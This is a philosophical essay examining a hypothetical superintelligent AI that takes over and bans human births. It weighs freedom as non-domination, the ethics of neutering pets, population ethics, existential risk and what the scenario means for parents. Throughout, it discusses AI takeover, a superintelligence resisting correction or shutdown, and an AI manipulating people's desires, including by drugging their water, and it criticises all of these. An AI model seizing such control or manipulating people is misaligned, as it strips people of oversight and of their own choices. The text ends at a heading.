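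China's and India's birth-control programmes are a poor guide to what an AI with perfect enforcement would do. Much of their cruelty came from botched operations, officials afraid of missing a target, and pregnancies that the state discovered late. An AI that prevented conception safely would avoid these problems, and there would be no forced abortions or hidden children. The programmes also give little evidence of how people would bear a total ban, because China let couples have at least one child and India aimed its campaign mainly at people who already had several.

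A ban that nobody could break would need constant surveillance, or some control over everyone's fertility from the start. Conly compares limits on births with laws against theft, and points out that governments don't follow every citizen with cameras, because that would be too intrusive. An unbreakable ban would also remove the ways people resisted the human programmes. Indian voters threw out the government that had sterilised them, and Chinese parents raised children whom the state had forbidden. If an AI banned births by mistake, people could neither vote it out nor have children anyway.

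## Whether good treatment makes up for being ruled

An AI could enforce a ban on births without hurting anybody, and give people everything else they wanted except a say in how the world runs. Many of them might call the AI benevolent. Whether they would also be free depends on what freedom is, which philosophers have long debated using the example of a slave with a kind master.

### The slave with a kind master

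On one view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on republicanism describes slaves whose master may whip them whenever he likes but is good-natured and mostly leaves them alone. By that definition, these slaves have a good deal of freedom, which many people find hard to accept.

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people under a benevolent overlord have no freedom. He is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition that dates to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In an interview with Persuasion, he explained that for the Romans, being free meant not having a "boss". He calls this freedom as non-domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power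 is arbitrary in his sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them.

*Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave who expects his master to step in if displeased will try to please him, so the master can control the slave without ever interfering.

A birth ban reduces people's freedom whether freedom means non-interference or non-domination, because it interferes with a major choice. If freedom means non-interference, people under the overlord are still free in everything except having children, but if it means non-domination, they aren't free in anything, because the AI could forbid marriage or music tomorrow and nobody could stop it.

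Pettit (2026) maintains in *Domination and Subordination* that slaves are unfree however much latitude they get, and that any domination reduces a person's freedom somewhat. He is partly answering the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks people's real objection is to being somebody's inferior. If Kolodny is right, an AI that ruled everyone alike might seem less objectionable than a human dictator, since no person would rank above any other. But many people would surely feel inferior to a machine that decided whether they could have a baby.

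### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's definition to explain why this would be bad luck. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, sets the argument out in steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

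1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would deny the first step, that freedom is worth wanting, but it leaves open how much freedom is worth. Someone could want to be free but care more about not dying of cancer. The next two steps depend on Pettit's definition of freedom, so anyone who equates freedom with non-interference won't accept them.

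Sparrow spends most of his effort on the fourth step. He argues that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator, unless they can resist him. This is his answer to the objection that a friendly AI's power might not seem arbitrary, since it would interfere only when that was good for people. In his reading of Pettit, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An AI that consulted everyone before each decision and listened carefully to the answers would meet only half of this requirement, because nobody could remove it.

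Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Nobody could do this with a superintelligence. He expects people would pander to it, as dogs and cats do to the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

Sparrow doesn't discuss births, but a birth ban makes his case easier. He has to persuade readers to worry about interference that might never happen, whereas under a ban the AI is already stopping people from having children they want.

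### Whether the AI's power could be acceptable

Domination might matter less if something reliably constrained the AI. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers three things that could make a superintelligence accept correction: it might value being corrected, its design might make resistance impossible, or it might be too weak to resist. The last contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence, and nobody has shown how to achieve the other two. If people had a working off switch, they could overrule the AI, so it would no longer be an overlord.

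The constraint could instead limit what the AI is able to want. Sparrow accepts that this might preserve freedom, but doubts that a machine with such limits would count as an agent. Luck seems right to reply that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Sparrow's more serious worry is that an AI with fixed motives might have a fixed idea of people's interests that differs from their own. If it were created convinced that births harm people, no evidence would change its mind.

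Several superintelligences could also keep each other in check, which Rost thinks might help. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter describes a fictional version of this in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where nothing can restrain the vast AIs called Minds except other Minds. The reader concludes that the humans are pets, perhaps beloved ones, and that pets can be "abused or spayed". Another reader objects that this drops the assumption that the Minds are benevolent. In the overlord scenario, though, the AI is assumed to be benevolent and still stops people from having children.

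People might consent to the AI's rule. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AI that offers to relieve people of tiring decisions, such as what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, until they become "happy slaves". John Stuart Mill thought nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his liberty to give up all future use of it. Consent is much less troubling when people can withdraw it, but they couldn't withdraw it from an overlord. Rost similarly argues that when elected governments periodically reauthorise a more limited AI, their approval becomes a formality once they can't effectively challenge what it does.

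A total ban on having children would remove one common problem with consent to being ruled, which is that later generations never gave it. Within eighteen years everybody alive would be an adult, and the AI could ask them all whether they consented. But for their consent to count, it would have to release anyone who said no and keep asking the others.

The best excuse for domination is that people would otherwise die. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he calls that prospect a "threat rather than promise". The excuse is much weaker if the AI is the source of the danger. Cicero mocked bandits who boast of having given life to the people they didn't kill, and an AI that took over the world and then spared everyone would have no better claim to gratitude. An AI that saved people from a war or a hostile rival would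 have a real claim. But saving people's lives wouldn't give it the right to decide whether they have children, just as it wouldn't give a lifeguard that right.

Luck gives the most ambitious reply, arguing that people shouldn't want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which people become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have under a ruler that interferes only when interfering is right.

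Luck also applies Sparrow's argument to God, who could interfere in anyone's choices and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should apparently hope that God doesn't exist. Some people have hoped this, including the writer Christopher Hitchens, who compared heaven to North Korea. For everyone else, the comparison depends on God being perfectly good by definition, which no AI is. Luck admits he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

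Luck seems right that domination can sometimes be worth accepting, but his argument gives little support to a birth ban. The AI in his example protects others from a massacre, and he says that any interference must be worth the loss of freedom. He thinks it would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a bit too harshly. A ban on having any children would need a far stronger reason than either case provides, unless being born is a terrible harm.

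People would also struggle to check whether the AI's reason was good. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority could be legitimate if obeying it helped people do what they already had reason to do. To tell whether it did, people would need to judge its record but not understand its reasoning. Rost points out that a superintelligence could influence the measures they used to judge it, and could change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. A birth ban would be especially hard to assess because, with ordinary lifespans, nobody would be left by the time its full results were known.

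An AI can mean well and still dominate people, so "benevolent overlord" isn't a contradiction. But "benevolent" is a generous description of a ruler that could easily allow births and refuses. The word fits best if the AI believes the ban is good for people, though overriding their own view of their interests is paternalism, which Pettit treats as a prime example of domination.

### Contentment that the AI arranged

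The AI might point out that its subjects are happy and don't want children. Their not wanting children may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that someone has adjusted to fit what is available. The standard example, from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

IEET's *Freedom*, an article on Pettit's work, describes a prisoner who adapts his wishes to the warden's. If freedom were just getting what you want, he could make himself free without leaving his cell, which is absurd. Isaiah Berlin compared choices to doors and thought your freedom depended on how many were open, including ones you don't want to go through. Pettit adds that freedom also requires that no doorkeeper be able to shut them.

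Consider three women who live under a birth ban and don't want children.

If a woman who never wanted children is content under the ban, that doesn't count in the AI's favour, because she would have been just as content without it. She has also lost the option of having children, which will matter if she changes her mind at 38.

The second woman wanted children until the AI talked her out of it. If its arguments were honest, and she could check them and hear the other side, there was nothing wrong with how she changed her mind. Her agreement would also be some evidence that the AI was right. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns of AI systems that could reliably override people's judgement and values, and a person might not notice the difference between being overridden in this way and being persuaded by a good argument.

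A critic, Queloz, similarly fears that personal AI advisers could manipulate their users "under conditions of unequal power". Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his design, if developers follow it, should rule out interference by third parties. That safeguard wouldn't help the second woman, because her adviser is also her ruler. The AI's decision to keep the ban is also suspicious, because it wouldn't need a ban if its arguments were good enough to convince everyone.

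The third woman wanted children until the AI put a drug in the water. She now feels exactly as the first woman does. If a good life is simply one that feels good, her contentment counts in full. The drug has also spared her years of grief, but the AI's own ban would have caused that grief.

Her contentment also can't show that the ban is a good policy. An AI that can produce contentment at will could do so under any policy, so:

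P(people are content | the policy is good) = P(people are content | the policy is bad)

When these two probabilities are equal, finding that people are content gives no reason to think better of the policy.

Parents, friends and evolution all influence whether people want children, and nobody thinks this makes the wish worthless. The AI's influence in the third case is wrong because it chose the result to suit its own policy, hid what it had done and left the woman no way back. Telling her the truth now might not settle whether she minds, because the drug could have changed that too. The AI should have asked her before the drug changed her.

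A harder case is a woman who knows about the ban, suffers from it and asks the AI to remove her longing for a child. Granting her request may well be kind, since she is informed and consents. But it wouldn't justify the ban, just as giving a sedative to a prisoner who can't sleep doesn't justify locking him up.

### Neutered pets

Wrenn makes much the same complaint about dogs and cats in *Is It Ethical to Keep Pets*, calling their contentment "entirely manufactured" by training and domestication. Pets are also the closest real case to a benevolent birth ban, because millions of people love their animals, provide for all their needs and have them neutered.

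In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should count as citizens. Kymlicka says in an interview with GBS Schweiz, *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, that humans made these animals dependent and now owe them membership in the society they serve. In *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?* (2013), Palmer examines what this means for neutering. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept limits on an animal's breeding when they serve that animal's interests. They also say that animals should exercise their reproductive rights without placing unfair burdens on others. They prefer methods that aren't very invasive, and suggest starting birth control after an animal has had a family.

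Palmer thinks cats make this difficult. A litter has about four kittens, and cats don't limit their own numbers, as feral cats show, so letting each female have one litter would still produce far too many cats. Yet she doesn't think routine neutering is clearly good for the cats. It lowers the risk of some tumours but makes obesity, and with it diabetes, more likely.

Palmer also considers the argument that neutered cats make better companions and so get better treatment. This amounts to saying that I may violate your rights if I will then be nicer to you. She notes that few rights theorists accept such reasoning when I could treat you just as well without the violation. An overlord that offered people a wonderful life on condition that they had no children would rely on the same argument.

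A total ban on human births would fail nearly all of Donaldson and Kymlicka's conditions. It wouldn't let people have a family before restricting them, and it would serve their interests only if antinatalists are right about what those interests are. The argument from unfair burdens is also weak, because humans largely regulate their own reproduction, as Donaldson and Kymlicka themselves say.

The legal scholar Gary Francione reaches a conclusion much closer to the overlord's. In *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, published on his website Abolitionist Approach, he argues that people must care for the domesticated animals that already exist but should not breed more. He and his partner love the five rescued dogs they live with, but they wouldn't let dogs breed even if theirs were the last two in the universe and every puppy were sure of an equally good home.

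His reason is that people have bred these animals to depend on their owners all their lives for food, water, exercise and everything else. In his view, a kind owner is at best a benevolent master. Francione also denies that animals have a right to reproduce. He argues that if dogs had one, billions of cows, pigs and chickens would too, and a vegan world would be overrun with animals.

An AI could adapt this argument by accepting that it dominates people, agreeing with Sparrow that nobody should have to live that way, and stopping births so that no one else would. But Francione's own reasoning explains why this wouldn't work. He thinks a dog can't simply go back to being a wolf, but that human slaves are still people who can live autonomous lives once they are no longer legally property. An AI that regretted ruling humans could therefore stop ruling them. To justify stopping births instead,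 it would have to show that humans couldn't manage without it, and people who remembered running the world themselves would have good grounds to disagree.

### What people know that cats don't

Palmer thinks neutered cats are unlikely to want or miss reproduction. The operation removes most of the desire along with the ability, and a cat doesn't know it could have had kittens. Even for animals, though, preventing births may leave a gap in their lives. Schiffmann, Schiffmann and Müller (2025) note in *Solvable challenges, meaningful lives* that breeding can take up a large part of a zoo animal's life, and that keepers may need to fill the gap.

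People would understand a birth ban as well as feel its effects. A woman who learned of it at 20 might already have chosen her future child's name, or a house with a spare room. She could work out that her parents would never be grandparents and that, with ordinary lifespans, her language would die with her generation. People might marry differently, save less or quit teaching long before the ban stopped any particular birth, and some would try to get round it.

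Unlike cats, people could also say that they object. Owners have to guess what is good for a cat, which is part of their excuse for deciding on its behalf. An AI could ask people what they wanted and would get billions of clear answers. People would also know about the rule against having children, as cats do not, and could resent it for the rest of their lives. That would be true even if, as the AI might argue, they understood its reasons no better than cats understand a vet's.

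The AI could make the comparison with cats more accurate by removing people's wish for children and their knowledge that anyone had ever had them. People might then be as untroubled as neutered cats, but only because the AI had removed much of what made them different from cats.

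## How good or bad the outcome would be

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres asked why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. The answer depends partly on a distinction between going extinct, the process in which the last people disappear, and being extinct, the state of the world once nobody is left. Someone may likewise dread dying in pain without minding the thought of no longer existing.

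On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that it causes suffering or cuts lives short. On a further-loss view, the empty world afterwards is also bad, because it lacks happiness, art, science or moral choice. Pro-extinctionists think the empty world would be better than one with people in it, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

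These groups mostly agree about a massacre, but they would disagree about a birth ban, because a ban need not kill anyone. Torres imagines an AI so persuasive that it convinces everyone of antinatalism, and humanity then dies out over about 120 years. If the arguments were good and the AI coerced nobody, someone with an equivalence view would presumably not object, but someone with a further-loss view would still see a tragedy. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

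An overlord's ban is involuntary, so even on an equivalence view it is bad to the extent that it hurts the living. Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, thinks knowing that humanity is ending could cause a kind of despair that ordinary catastrophes don't, much as Scheffler predicts.

Pro-extinctionists might like the result but not the method. The motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, "May we live long and die out", closely describes the overlord scenario, but the movement wants people to choose not to have children. Benatar accepts "dying-extinction", in which people die without being replaced, but rejects "killing-extinction". A ban on having children is an awkward case for him because it causes no early deaths but is imposed without consent. He thinks the last people's lives might be so miserable that creating a few more people, so that the population falls gradually,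 could be justified. A quota that shrank over several generations would therefore suit him better than a sudden ban.

### Four outcomes compared

Counting years of life shows how far apart these views are. The figures below are only illustrative. They assume that 8 billion people are alive at the takeover and that every year of life is equally good.

| Outcome | Years lived by everyone | Years lived by people alive at the takeover |
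|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at the takeover | 0 | 0 |
| Births stop and people live 40 more years each | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Births stop and people live 2,000 more years each | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Births continue for a million years, with ordinary lifespans and a constant 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |

On the total view, the best outcome is for generations to continue for a million years, which would produce 500 times as many years of life as the next best outcome, long lives without births. Ordinary lives without births come third, and death at the takeover comes last. Continued generations would match the long-lived childless population's total years of life after 2,000 years, and a 1 in 500 chance of lasting the full million years would be worth as much.

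If only existing people count, the best outcome is long lives without births, which is 50 times better than continued generations. Continued generations tie with a ban on births under ordinary lifespans, because people alive today get 40 more years either way. That tie is hard to accept, since the ban leaves no humans within about 120 years, while continued generations would carry human history on for a million years.

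The table leaves out the outcome most people would probably choose, in which the AI cures ageing and lets some people have children. If the population stayed at 8 billion for a million years, the total would again be 8 × 10¹⁵ years of life, and people alive at the takeover would still get 2,000 years each. This outcome is at least as good as anything in the table on both counts. Someone who cares only about existing people therefore has a strong reason to want a cure for ageing but no reason to want a ban on births.

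### What a longer life is worth to the living

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar comparison to work out when people should build a superintelligence, considering only the interests of those who already exist. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With ageing cured, they would have about 1,400, because their risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If building it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

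(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work, and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In most of his more detailed models, which allow for progress in AI safety, it is better to wait a little than to launch at once. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

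Bostrom's inequality would not change if the superintelligence also banned births, because the people it counts would still get their 1,400 years. He includes an adjustment for quality of life, but if having no children made life half as good, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent, because the lifespan is so long and every year counts equally.

Most people value distant years less than near ones, and Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years at several rates, including 3 per cent a year. At that rate, 40 years of life are worth about 23 undiscounted years, and 2,000 years are worth about 33. Someone who valued having children at more than ten undiscounted years would therefore rather age and die with a family. So even if only existing people count, whether a long childless life is better than an ordinary one with children depends heavily on how much they care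 about the far future.

Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy, so later years add little. He rejects it because it probably reflects the poor health and loneliness of old age today. He seems right, but people who stayed healthy might also spend centuries missing the children they couldn't have.

### Whether the unborn count

In his table, Benatar appeals to two common beliefs, that it is wrong to create a miserable person and that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. Philosophers call this pair the procreation asymmetry. The second belief makes a birth ban look fairly harmless to the people who would never be born.

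The simple person-affecting view fits that belief but doesn't explain the first. If only existing people count, then a plan to create a billion people in the year 3000 and torture them all their lives is no worse than a plan to create nobody, which hardly anyone can accept.

An obvious fix, counting the misery of future people but not their happiness, leads quickly to antinatalism. Suppose one life in a thousand is not worth living. With ordinary lifespans, holding the population at 8 billion takes 110 million births a year, and 110,000 of those would be bad lives. Because the happiness in the good lives would not count, even a wonderful world would have to stop having children.

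A generation that is happy to be the last is also a problem for the simple view. Suppose a drug gave everyone an extra week of healthy life but made them sterile, and nobody minded. If only existing people count, taking it would be an improvement, even though humanity would end in exchange for a week. Someone could reply that our intuitions about such a world are unreliable because it is so unlike ours. But an AI that can alter people's desires could create that world.

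A more careful position is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome showed that this is harder to defend than it sounds. His argument compares three outcomes: no child, a child whose lifetime well-being is 50, and the same child at 60. If both births are exactly as good as no birth, they must be exactly as good as each other, yet the child is plainly better off at 60.

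To avoid the contradiction, one can say that worlds with and without the child aren't precisely comparable. Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real gains and losses. Suppose that allowing births makes the living slightly worse off through crowding. The crowding is bad and the new people are neutral, so the change as a whole should be bad, but on this view it may be neither better nor worse. Someone weighing a ban's benefits to the living against the loss of future people would then get no answer.

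The total view gives a clear answer, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion. Suppose 8 billion people each have 100 units of well-being a year. A world of 900 billion people with one unit each would score higher, although their lives would be barely worth living. The same reasoning could support an AI that forced people to have more children than they wanted. Someone who condemns a birth ban purely because it lowers the total should be nearly as worried by contraception. Most people who hold the total view would want to add a rule against controlling other people's reproduction, but that rule would forbid the ban whatever the totals were.

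Human births would also matter little on the total view. The million years of generations in the table contain roughly 10¹⁴ lives, while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸, most of them simulated. On this view, the outcome would be far better if an AI filled the galaxies with happy minds and banned human births than if it let people have children and left the galaxies empty.

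More life might not raise the total, either. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen considers whether humanity's survival is desirable at all, and mentions the argument that people's terrible treatment of animals is a bad sign for how they would treat digital minds. This is a serious worry about a future that humans control, but a weaker reason for an overlord to ban births, because the overlord could prevent such mistreatment without getting rid of the people.

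### The value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. This would be a reason to want humanity to survive that doesn't depend on adding up happy lives. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) explains that Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. People who properly appreciate such things want them to last, but needn't want more of them.

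With ordinary lifespans, a birth ban would end humanity, and with it what Frick values, within about 120 years. If people live for thousands of years, it is less clear whether the ban would destroy what he values, because he leaves open what counts as humanity surviving, as the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out in a later paper, *‘Humanity’*. A forest whose trees never died or produced seedlings would still be a forest for a very long time. But Scheffler, in Fanciullo's account, thinks people have reason to extend the "chain of human generations", and a ban breaks that chain at once, however long the last generation lives.

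Fanciullo objects to giving humanity's survival any value beyond the well-being of its members. He imagines an endless future in which every life is barely not worth living, and then improves the lives one at a time until all are barely worth living. Suppose the value of the future is:

V = W + F

If humanity's survival has extra value beyond the well-being of future people, then it could be better for humanity to continue even if those people's lives contained slightly more bad than good in total. Defenders of this extra value could say that it counts only when lives are good enough, but Fanciullo thinks any such cut-off would be arbitrary.

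Frick can accept part of this, since he already allows that very bad lives could defeat the reason to keep humanity going. Also, a small F would produce strange results only when W was close to zero. In any case, the conflict would probably not arise under a benevolent superintelligence. The children it prevented would mostly have had good lives, so W and F would both count in favour of letting them be born.

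James Lenman is more doubtful that the end of humanity matters in itself. In "On Becoming Extinct" (2002), he points out that humanity will die out eventually, and argues that it is hard to say, from a timeless and impersonal standpoint, why later would be better than sooner. Human history has no natural length, so a ban on having children wouldn't end it too early. He thinks people have better reasons to care from the standpoint of their own generation, because they have children, projects and traditions that they want to continue.

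Lenman's argument works against anyone who thinks humanity has a proper span to fill. It is less convincing if good lives make the world better, since a later ending would usually leave room for more of them. The reasons he does accept would be the hardest for an overlord to answer, because they are reasons held by the people living under the ban, and the fact that humanity will end someday doesn't justify refusing those people children.

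### What the living could object to

Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result by a different route in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She uses contractualism, a theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people would never be born.
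2. Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. Existing people would suffer psychologically.

She argues that contractualists can object to extinction only on the grounds that it harms existing people. Someone who is never born can't object to a rule, and civilisation isn't a person. On this view, extinction wouldn't be wrong if it harmed no one's interests against their will.

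On Finneron-Burns's contractualist view, the extinction that followed a ban on having children would not be wrong in itself, but the ban would be wrong if it saved the AI only a little trouble. Millions of people would badly want children and would have strong personal reasons to reject a rule that let an AI stop them. To justify the ban, the AI would need to show that somebody had an even stronger objection to allowing births. It couldn't easily do so by adding up many small burdens on other people, because contractualists generally compare one person's objection with another's.

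In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020), Beard and Kaczmarek argue against the assumption that possible people have no claim to exist. Finneron-Burns and Frick hold that people who never exist can't be harmed by not existing. Metzinger's claim that non-existence is in anyone's best interest faces the same difficulty. Beard and Kaczmarek would have to explain who is harmed without implying that every couple who stops at two children wrongs the third child they could have had.

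In other work that Fanciullo describes, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that earlier generations made grave sacrifices for later ones, and that ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument would count against a ban even if nobody alive wanted children. It seems weaker than the complaints of the living, though, especially if the last generation enjoyed the benefits of those sacrifices for 2,000 years.

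### Whether it would be an existential catastrophe

A birth ban could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone under it was comfortable. Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes worlds in which people survive but are locked into a terrible future.

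If people had ordinary lifespans, a lasting ban on having children would end the human species. Under his definition, Bostrom might not count this as the extinction of "intelligent life" if the AI, which is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, went on to build a future worth having. Torres points out that people who agree on the need to avoid human extinction may therefore disagree about whether to protect our species. Ord also uses "humanity" broadly enough to include new moral agents that people might create.

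If people lived indefinitely, the species would survive a ban on having children, and how bad the outcome was would depend on how much of humanity's potential had been lost. Most of that loss might come from the AI's control of everything beyond Earth. In that case, the takeover would be the catastrophe and the ban would be a further harm. A quota on births could then also be part of an existential catastrophe, even though there would always be children.

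Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, which it wouldn't be when the ban began. People with ordinary lifespans would have about 50 years to resume natural births, and a cure for ageing that also preserved fertility would give them far longer. Torres cites estimates, ranging from 150 to 40,000 people, of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last. At the death rate given earlier, 1 in 2,000 a year, a population of 8 billion would fall to 40,000 after about 24,000 years and to 150 after about 36,000.

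A longer wait also gives the AI more chances to change its mind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lifting the ban each year. The probability that it does so within t years is:

P = 1 − 0.999ᵗ

This gives the AI about a 5 per cent chance of lifting the ban within 50 years and an 86 per cent chance within 2,000. Curing ageing would therefore make a mistaken ban much less likely to end humanity, although an AI that had permanently fixed its values would never lift it. The people under the ban could not tell which kind of AI they had.

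The essay *Unpicking Extinction* summarises Bostrom's view that people should put off irreversible changes until they are wiser, because many questions about what they want are still open. This is a good argument against a ban on having children, even for someone who suspects the antinatalists are right, since people who allow births can stop later. The essay also notes that it is unclear how much weight this argument deserves. It would deserve less if the lives in the meantime were terrible, but a benevolent overlord would presumably prevent that.

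### Whether AI successors would make up for the loss

Some people think humanity could die out without anything important being lost, because AIs would carry on. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson argues that future AIs will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and says most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that people are giving AIs their tendencies towards love, laughter, music, law and liberty, and that those AIs will pass them on. In his view, natural selection favours people who support their descendants, even very strange ones, so it is a mistake to fear AIs as a rival species.

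But what evolution favours doesn't determine what people should value. Evolution also favours men who father as many children as possible, and few people think men should therefore do so. Hanson defines genes so broadly that AIs could easily count as descendants, but this doesn't show that they would inherit what people care about most. For example, an AI that took over against its makers' wishes and stopped them from having families would have inherited little of their concern for liberty.

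Hanson's comparison also gives a reason to oppose an overlord. He imagines someone who wants to stop people leaving Earth because their descendants in space might dominate those who stayed. He thinks this is a mistake while nobody lives in space, but allows that taking sides might make sense once both groups exist. In the overlord scenario, humans and AIs both exist, and the AIs are preventing humans from having any descendants except AIs. People can be proud of AIs as their descendants without wanting them to stop humans having children.

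In "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), Derek Shiller argues that people should bring about their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial beings with better lives. He reasons that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. If people could design artificial beings with whatever traits they chose, he argues, those beings might have much better lives than humans do.

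The most pressing worry, which Tegmark raises about the robotic children in his "descendants" scenario, is that the artificial beings might not be conscious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a future full of advanced technology with nobody to enjoy it, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". A machine might talk fluently about its happiness and feel nothing. If the machines that replaced people felt nothing, the world would lose everything that matters on the total view, and the last generation of humans would have no reliable way to find out. This is a reason to delay replacing people at least until somebody understands consciousness much better.

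Even if the AIs were conscious and happy, Shiller's argument would still depend on the harm to existing people being small, and for many people being unable to have a family would be an enormous loss. It also assumes that humans and artificial beings compete for the same resources, but a superintelligence that could reach billions of galaxies wouldn't need the Earth. On the total view, it might still convert the Earth for a tiny gain. On almost any other view, it could create the better beings elsewhere and let people go on having children.

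A reader of *Unpicking Extinction* raises a different objection, that anyone who murdered us could hardly be a worthy successor, but wouldn't mind if humanity gradually turned into something else. A birth ban falls between these cases because the AI murders nobody but still decides for people that they will be the last humans. If people had freely chosen to raise artificial children and slowly stopped having biological ones, the successors would have a much better claim to be their heirs. That outcome would satisfy Finneron-Burns and perhaps Frick, depending on what he means by humanity, but someone who values the human species in particular would still regret it.

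## What the scenario means for the decision to have children

People who want children have to decide years before anyone can know whether an AI will take over, let alone what it would do about births. Those who discuss the question online mostly fear that AI will kill their children. With a birth ban, the worry would instead be that a child born before it would survive, perhaps for a very long time, but could never become a parent.

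### Whether a short life is fair to the child

One mother, writing on LessWrong about how AI has changed her thinking as a parent, recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war. The priest said yes. She agrees, because she thinks a reasonably happy life is worth having even if it ends early. Most children seem to her to enjoy themselves from about age one, so even another five or ten years would be worthwhile. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer.

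Children are unlikely to tell their mother that she shouldn't have had them, so this is weak evidence. One reader wondered whether people who lived through the atomic bombings of Japan would agree with her. She limits her argument to futures where the worst outcome is death, and says she hasn't properly thought through dystopia or torture.

In *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, a thread on the same forum, the original poster had always expected to have children but now found the idea distressing. They worried that if AI was going to kill everyone, the children's happiness might be meaningless and their parents might be mourning them from the first day. Most commenters disagreed, arguing that a happy child makes the world better whatever happens later, and that every parent already knows their children will die eventually. One commenter had worked for about four years at Soares's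 institute, expected disaster as strongly as almost anybody, and was having a child that year anyway.

Another reply is that people had children even when fewer than half of all children reached adulthood. One objection is that smallpox killed children separately, whereas AI would kill them all together. If each of a family's four children has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of losing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If a single event with the same odds decides whether all four live or die, the chance of losing them all is 50 per cent. Parents who could bear the death of one child might reasonably refuse the risk of losing all their children together.

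An antinatalist in a later LessWrong discussion thinks it is worse to create a child you expect to die at ten than one who dies unexpectedly. The child would never learn to drive or have a first kiss, and might feel like the victim of a cruel joke. Another commenter replies that this child would die at about the same time as everybody else, so its life wouldn't be shorter than its friends' lives. That might spare the child some envy, but it would still miss the years after ten.

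Much of this debate is irrelevant if the danger is a birth ban. The child would grow up, learn to drive and fall in love, and might live for 2,000 years if the AI cured ageing. Her loss would be narrower. She would have no children or grandchildren and would spend nearly all her life without anyone much younger than herself. If she never wanted a family, she might lose little except the choice. Benatar and Shiffrin would have the same objections to her birth with or without a ban.

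### Whether a ban would give the child a complaint against her parents

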